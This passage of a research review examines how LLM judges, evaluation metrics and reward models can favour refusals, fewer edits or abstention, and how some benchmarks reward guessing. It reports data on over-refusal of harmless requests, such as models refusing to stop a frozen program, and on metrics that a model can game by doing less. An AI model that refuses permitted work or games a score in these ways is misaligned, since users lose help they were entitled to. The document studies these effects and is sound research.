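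Rigidity could help explain why judges are more lenient than Chatbot Arena visitors toward ethical refusals, because the visitors' safety line is looser than the one developers teach. It is less useful for explaining the refusal to stop a frozen Linux program, since that request isn't close to anyone's line. A judge would approve of that refusal only if it had learned a misplaced line, for instance from training data in which "kill" mostly appeared in requests that the model refused. Alloula and colleagues' judges labelled items one at a time and never had to choose between a refusal and an answer, so the effect of rigidity on selection is still untested.

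### Judges that relaxed when told to

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found judges much more flexible. They gave five judges records of what AI agents had done, first with a strict policy and then with a lenient one. The strict policy used phrases such as "must not" and counted any violation, while the lenient one used "should avoid" and counted only clear and significant violations. Switching policies changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Of the 516 changes, 515 were from unsafe to safe.

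That is hard to reconcile with the idea that judges can't become more lenient, but the two experiments tested different changes. Weng and colleagues adjusted the threshold for every risk at once, whereas Alloula and colleagues mostly moved the line for particular topics. The strict policy may also have made the judges stricter than usual, in which case the lenient policy would only have brought them back toward their usual line, without requiring them to give up anything they had learned.

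Weng and colleagues' judges also reacted to changes that should not have mattered. Moving a policy's exceptions to the front, without changing their content, changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than repeating the same prompt did. GPT-5.6, the largest judge in the study, didn't have this problem. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe, though some of these would have changed on a rerun anyway. A developer could therefore accidentally make a judge more cautious by adding details that only make the prompt look more official.

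### Whether judges make the same mistakes

If judges share a line learned in training, they should tend to be wrong about the same cases. Models do make many of the same mistakes in general. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Errors matched slightly more often between models from the same developer. They also matched more often between more accurate models, even those from different developers.

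Kim and colleagues then used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same developer, because the judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The result resembles self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output. The shared-training explanation applies the same mechanism to needless refusals, but the questions here tested knowledge, not safety.

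Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, included safety. They gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 300 pairs of responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of human preferences that covers safety. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.60, where 0 would mean that their errors were unrelated and 1 that they always erred together. For five smaller open-weight judges with the same style of prompt it was 0.29. Hossain and colleagues convert the average correlation ρ between n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

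n_eff = n/(1 + (n - 1)ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.60 provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote agreed with the human labels 68% of the time, slightly less than their individual average of 71%. Adding judges from other developers may therefore do little to correct a shared bias.

The cause of these shared errors is unclear. On another benchmark, errors were about as strongly correlated among leading models from different developers as among three Gemini models, so one company's policy can't be the only cause. Similar safety training could explain the correlation, but so could training on similar web text. Some of the human labels may also be wrong, in which case every good judge would appear to make the same mistake. The correlation counts errors that are too lenient as well as too cautious, so it doesn't show that the judges shared a preference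 for caution.

Hossain and colleagues tried to produce the effect by training three small models on preference pairs. The correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. But the training lasted only 100 steps and used about 200 pairs, so it is a poor approximation of how a developer trains a chat model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) was also inconclusive. Its two kinds of automated judge made many of the same errors and tended to give lower scores than human raters. Shared training could explain this, but so could overly literal reading or a tendency to avoid top marks, and the data couldn't distinguish between these causes.

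### Where judges disagree about safety

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that judges agreed much less than one would expect if they shared a safety line. Six judges assessed GPT-4o-mini's responses to 356 prompts, in English and in translations into five other languages. In 300 of the prompts, users asked the model for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for decisions such as whom to hire. The other 56 concerned violence, crime and other overt harms.

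The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. When the judges rated whether an English response was safe, alpha was 0.60 for the overt harms and -0.04 for advice and decisions. They agreed much more on whether the model had refused a harmful request, with an alpha of 0.90.

Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out on advice and decisions by marking most responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. Using it as a selector would probably produce fewer direct answers to financial questions than using another judge on the same candidates. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the models have no common definition of safety.

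GPT-4o-mini, which had written the responses, gave every response about advice and decisions the same safety verdict, evidently "safe". The agreement figures imply that judges from Meta, Google and Cohere also gave one verdict about 98% of the time or more. The simplest explanation is that most judges considered these responses acceptable, rather than that GPT-4o-mini favored its own.

Judges can share errors and still disagree widely if they draw similar lines for overt harm and different ones for advice. That would count against the shared-training explanation, because most of the ethical refusals in Pasch's data followed prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool hadn't flagged. A narrower claim is easier to defend, that a generator and judge from the same developer may share that developer's particular caution. If so, switching to another developer's judge could reduce the caution, or increase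 it if the new judge were Haiku.

### An experiment that would isolate safety training

None of these studies compared judges that differ only in their safety training. Alloula and colleagues included GPT-OSS-20b and a version that OpenAI fine-tuned for safety checks. But that fine-tuning taught the model to apply policies, and the original already had safety training. Li and colleagues found similar overall preferences before and after alignment training, which usually teaches helpfulness and safety together. Because refusals are rare, overall preferences could stay similar even if a judge's treatment of refusals changed.

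A cleaner experiment would train two judges from the same pretrained model, using the same instruction-following data for both but adding safety training for only one. Both judges would then compare the same candidates, including full answers, hedged answers and refusals, for harmless, borderline and harmful prompts on which users had already voted. If safety training causes the selector-user gap, the gap should be larger for the safety-trained judge. If both judges overrate refusals equally, the cause must be something else, such as their pretraining text or the kinds of error they detect.

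The researchers could make two generators in the same way and have each judge score the output of both. If shared training matters in its own right, the safety-trained judge should score refusals from the safety-trained generator higher than equally unhelpful refusals from the other generator. A third judge, trained on safety data that also marked needless refusals as mistakes, would show whether a developer can teach a model to recognise harmful requests without teaching it to approve of refusing harmless ones.

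## Audits of evaluation metrics that reward doing less

A scoring rule, or metric, can favour caution even when the program applying it makes no mistakes and has had no safety training. Developers use metrics to choose prompts, reward models during training and decide which version to release. A metric used this way is a selector, so any credit it gives for doing less can affect what users receive. Automatic grammar correction is the clearest case because researchers can count the words a system changed.

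### Valid corrections that count as mistakes

Researchers test a grammar corrector by comparing its edits with a reference, which is a version of the same sentences corrected by annotators. An edit that matches the reference earns credit, and any other edit counts as a mistake.

There are often many ways to fix an error. One standard test set contains the sentence "This is especially to people who are overseas." One annotator changed it to "especially true for people" and another to "especially relevant to people". A system that wrote "especially important to people" would match neither and lose marks for a good correction.

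Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, collected many corrections of 52 short sentences from crowdworkers. They estimated that each sentence had more than 1,300 possible corrections on average. Most were rare, but annotators accepted even the rarest as valid 78% of the time. Test sets usually have only one or two reference corrections per sentence. Choshen and Abend simulated a perfect corrector that always produced a valid correction and chose among them as people do. With two references per sentence, it scored only 0.42 out of 1 on F0.5, the field's usual metric. Two real systems scored higher while changing much less than people do.

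Leaving a phrase alone earns credit whenever the phrase was correct. Suppose a system thinks that a phrase has a 70% chance of being wrong and that its own correction has a 60% chance of being valid. If the references include 40% of valid corrections, editing has a 24% chance of earning credit (0.6 × 0.4) and leaving the phrase alone has a 30% chance. The system scores better by doing nothing, although its correction would probably have been valid. In Choshen and Abend's notation, a system has an incentive not to edit when

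p_correct × p_coverage < 1 - p_detect.

The systems examined, most of them from a 2014 competition, did change very little. Annotators changed six words in 36 of the test sentences, while no system changed that many in more than five. Systems were most likely to neglect errors with many possible repairs, such as a badly chosen noun or verb, and least likely to neglect those with few, such as a wrong plural ending. But errors with many repairs may be harder to fix, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the metric caused the neglect.

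A reranking experiment by Choshen and Abend gives better evidence. They took 100 candidate corrections per sentence from one system and kept the candidate that scored highest against the references, which is best-of-N with the metric as the selector. When they increased the number of references from one to ten and kept the candidates the same, the chosen corrections changed more words. They found the same effect in text simplification, where a system rewrites difficult sentences in plainer language. The reranker left 50 sentences unchanged with one reference per sentence and 29 with eight.

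The reranker had access to the reference answers, so the experiment shows which outputs score best on the metric, but not what a system would learn from training on it. No corpus had enough references to test the effect of training. Collecting more references isn't a practical solution, because even with 20 per sentence, a perfect corrector would exactly match one of them only about half the time.

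### The chance of credit that an edit needs

Precision is the share of a system's edits that earn credit, and recall is the share of the reference edits that the system makes. F0.5 combines the two and gives precision more weight. If a system proposes P edits, C of them earn credit and the references contain R edits, then

F0.5 = 1.25C/(P + 0.25R).

One more edit adds 1 to the bottom of this fraction. If the edit has a probability q of earning credit, it adds 1.25q to the top on average. The score therefore rises only if 1.25q is greater than the current score F, which means

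q > F/1.25.

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. Its formula is 2C/(P + R), so an edit needs only q > F/2.

Suppose a system has proposed 1,000 edits, the references contain 1,000, and 500 match. F0.5 and F1 are both 0.5, so another edit needs more than a 40% chance of matching the references to raise the expected F0.5, but only more than 25% to raise the expected F1. The system is considering 100 more edits, each 80% likely to be valid. The references cover 40% of valid edits, so each has a 32% chance of matching. Making all 100 would be expected to lower F0.5 from 0.500 to 0.493 and raise F1 from 0.500 to 0.507. Tuning the system on F0.5 will therefore teach it to skip these edits, although about 80 of them would have been valid.

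This result requires both the incomplete references and the extra weight on precision. With complete references, the same edits would have an 80% chance of credit and raise F0.5 to 0.537.

The weight on precision is deliberate. *Neural Grammatical Error Correction for Romanian* (2026) gives the usual reason: a corrector should suggest a change only when it is quite sure, and a missed correction matters less than a wrong one. That makes sense for language learners, who may trust a wrong suggestion, but it doesn't justify withholding a valid correction just because the annotators wrote a different one.

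### Language models that edit too much

Chat models, by contrast, edit too much when asked to correct a text. They also swap synonyms and polish sentences that had nothing wrong with them. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, compared a simple request for corrections with a prompt that demanded minimal edits. The stricter prompt raised F0.5 by 1.1 to 10.9 points for six of seven models and barely changed it for the seventh. It also lowered recall by 6 to 22 points, so the models missed more of the errors that annotators had corrected.

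Karpo and Chernodub then had Claude Opus 4.6 revise the prompt, one change at a time, and kept a change only if it raised F0.5. For all three commercial models in this experiment, this produced what they call "precision-first" rules. Most changes meant to catch more errors did not raise F0.5. This resembles drift, except that F0.5 was used to select prompts instead of answers, and the models had started out editing too freely.

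The best prompt gave Gemini 3.1 Pro an F0.5 of 0.783 on a standard test, almost equal to the best fine-tuned single model. At that score, a further edit needs about a 63% chance of credit to raise the expected score. If the references cover only 60% of valid edits of some kind, making an edit of that kind would lower the expected score, even if the edit were certain to be valid.

Developers also build this caution into training and selection. *CSRP* (2026) describes a Chinese text corrector trained by reinforcement learning with a reward meant to suppress unnecessary edits. Its precision of 57% was the highest among the systems compared, and its F0.5 of 51% implies a recall of about 36%. The paper calls the trade-off intentional.

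*Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) describes a system that generates several corrections of a sentence and keeps the edits that enough of them share. Voting raised F0.5, but the paper didn't address missed errors. Voting could make missed errors more common where an error has many good repairs, because ten drafts might fix the same phrase in ten ways and no fix would win the vote.

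### Whether people prefer the smaller edit

In *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024), annotators ranked GPT-3.5's corrections above a human reference that made minimal edits, which casts doubt on the idea that such models change too much.

Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JELV*, checked how well metrics agreed with the same kind of human ranking. On social media texts, F0.5 scores from ERRANT, a standard program for comparing edits, correlated at 0.63 with people's rankings of twelve systems. When the researchers added two sets of fluent rewrites, the correlation fell to -0.53. A language model judge's correlation fell only from 0.95 to 0.92.

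With so few systems, two unusual ones can change a correlation a lot. The rank correlation fell from 0.63 to 0.02, which suggests that ERRANT's ranking became unrelated to the human ranking rather than reversed. Even so, ERRANT undervalued larger changes that people liked, while the judge mostly did not. These people were annotators following instructions, so users of a writing tool might feel differently about having their sentences rewritten.

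Zhan and colleagues propose having a model re-examine each edit that doesn't match a reference, and giving credit if the edit is valid. Combined with a fluency score, this raised the correlation to 0.97 when the rewrites were included. They also estimated from the data how heavily to penalise needless changes to correct text. Across the whole benchmark, the penalty that best matched people's rankings of systems was less than a fifth of the ordinary penalty for other bad edits. This suggests people are fairly tolerant of needless changes, but the evidence is weak because estimates from the two halves of the benchmark ranged from 0 to 1.81 times the ordinary penalty.

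*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) proposes scoring the corrected text instead of the edits. In *Reference-less Measure of Faithfulness for Grammatical Error Correction* (2018), Choshen and Abend instead compare the meaning of a sentence before and after correction. In one of their examples, a good correction scored 0.71 and a poor one 0.33, although the good one changed more words. A score for meaning alone would still favour doing nothing, since an unchanged sentence keeps its meaning perfectly. Choshen and Abend intend their measure to be one part of an evaluation that also checks grammar.

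### Safety scores that count only harmful prompts

If a safety test contains only harmful prompts and counts refusals, a model that refuses everything gets full marks. *SLIM* (Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo, 2026) shows how such a score can affect the choice of a model. Its method, also called SLIM, merges several fine-tuned versions of one model by mixing their weights, and looks for the mixture with the best average score in five areas: following instructions, mathematics, coding, translation and safety. The safety score is the percentage of harmful prompts that the model refuses. Refusing ten more harmful prompts in every hundred therefore adds two points to the average, however many harmless prompts the model also starts refusing.

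The researchers checked for this by running the final models on 940 harmless prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, SLIM's mixture refused 16.3% of them, the highest rate among 11 methods. They then replaced the safety score with a balanced score, which averages the percentage of harmful prompts refused and the percentage of harmless prompts not refused. A model that refuses everything scores 50.

The table compares SLIM with evolutionary merging, which searches for a good mixture by trial and error. Evolutionary merging used 200 evaluations, and SLIM used 36. The averages come from tests that neither method used to choose its mixture.

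| Llama 3.1 8B | SLIM | Evolutionary merging |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 75.6% | 52.6% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 16.3% | 3.3% |
| Average with the original safety score | 47.3 (1st) | 45.7 (3rd) |
| Average with the balanced safety score | 48.1 (2nd) | 50.1 (1st) |
| Average without safety | 40.2 (3rd) | 44.0 (1st) |

The one-sided score changed which method ranked first, but its effect was modest. SLIM still led the methods limited to 36 evaluations when the score also counted refusals of harmless prompts. On a second model, Gemma 2 9B, SLIM refused 5.6% of harmless prompts and ranked fourth under both scores. On Llama, SLIM's balanced safety score was higher than evolutionary merging's, 79.6 against 74.6, so it wasn't just refusing at random.

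The choice of mixture may have depended more on how much safety counted in the score. On Llama, SLIM gave 30% of the weight to a version fine-tuned for safety. Jeong and colleagues predict that SLIM would have dropped this version if safety had counted half as much, though they didn't build and test that mixture. Tests for false refusals exist, but they can affect a choice like this only if developers include them in the score they use to make it.

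### Test prompts and real traffic

A balanced score still treats harmful and harmless prompts as equally common. Suppose a safety filter catches 95% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On a test with 500 of each, it flags 475 harmful prompts and 25 harmless ones, so 95% of its flags are right.

Now suppose the same filter screens 10,000 prompts from users, and 1% of them are harmful. It flags 95 of the 100 harmful prompts and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 590 flags, or 16%, are right, though a developer who saw only the test result might expect 95% to be right.

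The same arithmetic changes the comparison between the merged models. If their test rates held for those 10,000 prompts, SLIM's mixture would refuse about 76 harmful prompts and 1,614 harmless ones, while the evolutionary mixture would refuse about 53 and 327. SLIM's mixture would refuse 23 more harmful prompts but also 1,287 more harmless ones, or about 56 for each additional harmful prompt refused.

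In practice, SLIM would probably refuse fewer harmless prompts than this estimate suggests, because nearly half of the harmless test prompts were adversarial and SLIM refused those more often. The share of harmful prompts is also an assumption. A developer still needs to estimate that share, how often SLIM would refuse harmless prompts, and how much harm the extra refusals would prevent before deciding whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

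### Refusals that disappear before scoring

Some evaluations discard refusals before scoring. This is common in tests of whether a model treats groups of people differently, where "I can't assist with that request" seems to contain nothing to score. The model's result then depends only on the prompts it answered, so refusing carries no penalty.

*Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek et al., 2026) examined this step with three small models. The prompts described Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. Some asked how the model would feel about a situation, such as renting a room to the person, and others asked what to do, such as whether to offer housing assistance. Of 720 responses, 154 were refusals, all from Llama 3.1 8B.

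On the questions about actions, Llama refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. Discarding the refusals left two answers about North Koreans and 27 about Americans, so the test provided almost no evidence of how Llama treated the two groups.

The researchers then put the refusals back and ran seven tools for detecting bias, three of them based on wording and four of them model judges. None identified the difference in refusals:

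- A list of biased terms found almost nothing in the refusals, so including them made North Koreans look better treated than before.
- A list of hateful terms seemed to pick up the difference, but only because it contained the word "can" and the program had split "can't" in two.
- A classifier trained on toxic comments flagged no refusals.
- Two Gemma judges flagged most responses, whether or not they were refusals.
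- A Llama judge flagged 14% of the refusals on one set of questions and 9% on the other, and a Mistral judge flagged 2% and none.

Including refusals therefore lowered the difference between nationalities measured with the Llama judge, and with the Mistral judge on the one set where it flagged anything. For 10 of the 17 refusals that the Llama judge flagged, its explanation named the refusal itself as the harm. But a judge that scores one response at a time can't detect that a model refuses one group more often than another.

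Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate for each group next to the bias found in the answers. This requires a reliable way to count refusals, but not a better judge. Counting them can be hard. Their original search pattern missed 20 refusals that used a curly apostrophe in "can't". This error made Llama appear to refuse questions about North Koreans only 1.15 times as often as questions about Americans, instead of 1.76 times.

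Only one of the three models refused anything, and all three were small, so the study doesn't show how often this distorts published results. It cites three earlier evaluations that discarded such responses. A developer who chose a model by such a score could end up with the one that refused difficult questions most often.

### Being accurate by saying less

A similar problem affects scores for factual precision, the share of an answer's statements that are true. Suppose a model writes a biography with ten statements, eight of them true, for a precision of 80%. If the model deletes all but the statement it is surest of, the precision will probably rise to 100%, but the biography will be useless.

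Scoring coverage as well removes most of this incentive. If a good biography would contain 20 particular facts, the long version covers 40% of them and the short one 5%. Combining precision and coverage with the F1 formula gives 0.53 for the long version and 0.10 for the short one.

Saying less can also be the right choice. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last row of the table is calculated from the others.

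| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right, among questions answered | 46% | 24% |

Gpt-5-thinking-mini scores clearly higher on precision, shown in the last row. O4-mini scores slightly higher on the share of all questions answered correctly, which serves here as a measure of coverage. Most users would presumably prefer gpt-5-thinking-mini in this case, since it gave only two fewer right answers per hundred questions than o4-mini and 49 fewer wrong ones.

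In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) want evaluations to consider both how much of what a model says is accurate and how comprehensive it is, but to give accuracy more weight. For long answers, they think it natural to consider the number of errors. The simpler alternative, which treats any answer containing a falsehood as wrong, favours short answers. If each statement has a 98% chance of being true and errors are independent, an answer with 10 statements is error-free 82% of the time, and one with 30 only 55% of the time.

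A coverage score is only as good as its list of facts, and judges are poor at drawing up these lists. An answer gets no credit for a useful fact that isn't on the list, just as a grammar corrector gets no credit for an edit the annotators didn't make.

### Tests that reward guessing

Many of the best-known benchmarks discourage caution. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess never scores lower than admitting ignorance and scores higher when it is right. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its marking guide, that answer could still score lower than one with invented facts.

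The 2026 version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, includes an experiment with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. Each model answered the SimpleQA questions twice and checked whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and declined to answer if they didn't. This reduced errors for all four models, but it also reduced their accuracy, the share of questions they answered correctly. A developer who selected on accuracy alone would have rejected the more cautious version of all four models.

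The researchers' remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 - t) points and "I don't know" scores zero, a model with a probability p of being right should expect

p - (1 - p) × t/(1 - t)

points from answering. This is positive only when p is greater than t. A penalty of 1 therefore makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 3 above 75%. When the questions stated the rule, the self-checking version scored higher at every penalty. That included a penalty of zero, where the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

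The grammar metrics can also be described by how likely an extra answer or edit must be to earn credit before it raises the score.

| Scoring rule | Chance of credit needed |
|---|---|
| Share of all questions answered correctly | above 0% |
| F1, when the score is 0.5 | above 25% |
| F0.5, when the score is 0.5 | above 40% |
| Right answers minus wrong answers | above 50% |
| Right answers minus three times wrong answers | above 75% |
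| Precision, when it is 80% | above 80% |

The rules in the table shift from rewarding guessing near the top to rewarding holding back near the bottom. With penalties of 3 or 9, all four models in the 2026 experiment scored below zero when they didn't check their answers, so a model that never answered would have beaten them. On OpenAI's figures, even a penalty of 1 would give gpt-5-thinking-mini a score of -4 and o4-mini a score of -51, while a model that never answered would score 0. Kalai and colleagues treat negative scores as evidence of overconfidence. That is fair, because a model could score above zero by answering only when it was sure enough, but a developer who simply kept the top scorer would keep the model that never answers.

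These experiments concern models that don't know an answer, so they bear on technical refusals more than ethical ones. They also show why no single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that a wrong answer about how many people an elevator can carry is worse than a small mistake in helping a student revise. A penalty that makes a model careful enough about the elevator would make it too reluctant to help the student.

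## Tests of reward models: refusals, expressions of doubt and wrong answers

Researchers can tell from a metric's formula whether it rewards holding back, but a reward model learns its scoring rule from preference data, so they have to test it on pairs of responses where one is known to be better. These tests show no general preference for caution. Some reward models favour refusing even harmless requests, but more of them favour complying even with harmful ones. Reward models also tend to give a wrong answer a lower score when it includes an expression of doubt.

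### Refusals of harmless and harmful requests

A refusal is the better response to 490 of the 740 safety prompts in RewardBench, so a reward model that always scored refusals higher would be right 66% of the time. The table therefore shows harmful and harmless XSTest prompts separately, using figures from Lambert and colleagues for how often each of several models scored the better response higher. A figure below 50% in the third column means that the model usually gave the higher score to refusing a harmless request.

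| Model | Harmful prompts: refusal preferred | Harmless prompts: answer preferred | Leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | 97% | 94% | Handles both |
| GPT-4o, as a judge | 97% | 95% | Handles both |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 100% | 87% | Handles both |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | 92% | 57% | Refusal |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 81% | 42% | Refusal |
| Beaver-7B cost model | 99% | 35% | Refusal |
| UltraRM-13B | 65% | 94% | Compliance |
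| PairRM | 36% | 95% | Compliance |
| Beaver-7B reward model | 16% | 79% | Compliance |

The full results cover about 80 models. Ten preferred the refusal on most of the harmless XSTest prompts, and 20 preferred compliance on most of the harmful ones, so excessive compliance was more common than excessive refusal.

The two Beaver models are designed to work together, one scoring harm and the other helpfulness. The harm model's combined safety score is a respectable 82%, which hides the fact that it scored refusals above answers on 65% of the harmless prompts. Neither result shows how the pair would behave.

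Seven of the ten models that leaned toward refusal are Qwen1.5 chat models, which nobody built as reward models. Their developers trained them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a generator on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Researchers can still derive a score from such a model:

score = β × log(probability after training / probability before training)

Here β is a constant, and the formula leaves out a term that is the same for every response to a prompt. The score measures how much training changed a response's probability, not how likely the response is. A refusal that became four times as likely would outscore an answer that became 1.2 times as likely, even if the answer was still far more common. The Qwen results suggest that training pushed these models toward refusals, but don't show how often the models refuse.

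All these models date from 2024 or earlier. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one that then led the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench. The five averaged 70% on RewardBench 2, but that overall score can't show whether their mistakes on refusals tend to favor refusing or answering.

### What the preference data teaches

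In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) made the comparison on harmless prompts stricter. GPT-4o wrote both an answer and a refusal for each of 157 prompts, and refused only because the researchers had instructed it to be overcautious, so a reward model couldn't succeed just by recognising the stronger writer. A reward model could still do that on the 284 harmful prompts, where GPT-4o wrote the refusals and a smaller, uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers.

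The model with the best overall score, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored the refusal higher in 98% of comparisons on harmful prompts and the answer higher in 93% of those on harmless prompts. For Nemotron-340B-Reward, a far larger model, the figures were 97% and 78%.

Liu and colleagues also tested 13-billion-parameter models from the Tulu series, which were trained on different preference data sets of similar size. Some were ordinary reward models and others were trained with DPO. The figures below come from comparisons between responses in the same style.

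| Preference data | Type | Harmful prompts: refusal preferred | Harmless prompts: answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons | DPO | 96% | 59% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons | Reward model | 90% | 67% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | DPO | 30% | 94% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | Reward model | 46% | 77% |
| Nectar (labels from GPT-4) | DPO | 85% | 90% |
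| Nectar (labels from GPT-4) | Reward model | 88% | 66% |
| Stack Exchange votes | DPO | 76% | 72% |
| Stack Exchange votes | Reward model | 49% | 89% |

Reward models trained on Anthropic's data and on the Arena votes leaned in opposite directions, consistent with what is known about the people who supplied the preferences. Anthropic's crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers, while Arena visitors disliked refusals. This is some of the best evidence that training data can make a selector prefer refusals.

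This comparison isn't a clean test of safety training, because the data sets also differ in their prompts, their responses and the people who judged them. Training data doesn't fully determine how a model scores refusals. With Nectar, the DPO model handled both harmful and harmless prompts well, but the ordinary reward model scored refusals above answers for a third of the harmless ones.

The Arena results also show that copying users' preferences can lead a model to favor harmful answers. The DPO model trained on users' votes rarely ranked a refusal above an answer to a harmless request, but it ranked the harmful answer higher on 70% of the harmful prompts.

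### Long refusals against short answers

Each response in RM-Bench comes in three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists. The researchers can therefore compare a short good response with an elaborate bad one. In one prompt, the user asks how to bomb an enemy base in the video game *Battlefield 3*. The short good response is to call in an airstrike or send tanks. The most elaborate refusal contains an apology followed by "positive gaming strategies" such as teamwork.

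The extra text made some reward models much more likely to prefer the refusal. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM preferred the helpful answer 93% of the time when both responses had the same style, but only 58% of the time when the refusal was more elaborate. For InternLM2-20B-Reward, the rate fell from 78% to 54%. The rate for Skywork's model barely changed, from 93% to 90%, and the rate for SOLAR-10.7B rose from 82% to 94%.

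A reward model can therefore pass a test that uses short stock refusals and still score a long, well-formatted refusal above a brief answer. People may also favor longer refusals somewhat, since the longer ethical refusals in Pasch's data won more often with Arena visitors.

### Answers with an admission of doubt

Hedging can mean surrounding an answer with warnings, as candidate B does in the Linux example, or admitting that the answer may be wrong. Fein and colleagues studied the second kind. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on four sets of questions covering school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning.

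They argue that a reward model with some ability on a task should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. None of the five models did this reliably, and all of them generally preferred the plain wrong answer to the hedged wrong one. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the right answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't.

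The first two columns of figures are averages over the four question sets, calculated from the paper's results.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong answer | Accuracy lost by hedging the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points |
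| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points |

In one exception to the pattern in the averages, the AllenAI model preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time on PlausibleQA, where the wrong answers are chosen to be believable. DeBERTa, an older model, lost the least accuracy partly because it started out right only about half the time.

Even on questions they had got wrong, the three Skywork models scored a right answer higher when it was stated without doubt, between 79% and 100% of the time depending on the question set. Marking down doubt might be reasonable on questions a reward model can answer itself, but these models seem to penalise the wording whether or not doubt is justified.

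Fein and colleagues could remove most of the penalty with a simple change to the reward model. They averaged its internal states for hedged answers, subtracted the average for plain ones, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction p that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the internal state h of any new response before the model scored it:

corrected state = h - (p · h)p

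The average loss of accuracy shrank to between -3.6 and 1.8 points, and the average score on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models tended to score the plain version higher on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and the hedged version higher on the others.

Stated confidence can be informative, though. Fein and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Leng and colleagues, which attached confidence ratings from 0 to 10 to responses, as earlier evidence of the bias against doubt. In their own test, they labeled each right answer "low", "medium" or "high" confidence and checked whether a reward model preferred higher confidence on the questions it ranked correctly. Before any correction, the correlation was at most 0.35. Fully removing the confidence directions raised it from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. A milder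 correction worked better for Skywork-Llama-8B, so a developer would have to tune the strength for each model.

### Where the dislike of hedging comes from

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, had already found a strong penalty for hedging in the DeBERTa model. They gave it questions about capital cities with openings such as "I think it's". Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones averaged -1.86, so scores did not simply rise with expressed confidence.

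The researchers then looked at four data sets used to train the reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that annotators rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic wording was also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%, so annotators had not favoured it either.

The annotators' preference for plain texts over hedged ones was much weaker than the model's. They chose plain texts 9% more often. Even if that means a split of about 55 to 45, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a score difference of only 0.2. The model's scores differed by 5.9, which would predict that the plain text wins more than 99% of the time.

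This comparison is rough because the annotators judged whole texts, while the model scored fragments. In Fein and colleagues' test, the same model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer about a third of the time. Still, the reward model may have turned a slight human preference into a strong one.

Arena visitors also disliked responses that admitted limits, so a selector that penalizes hedging may match users' preferences. The penalty may still work against users' interests, because hedging can prompt people to check an answer. Zhou and colleagues asked people whether they would rely on an AI agent's answers about obscure capitals or look them up. People relied on plain statements about 90% of the time and looked up hedged ones about as often.

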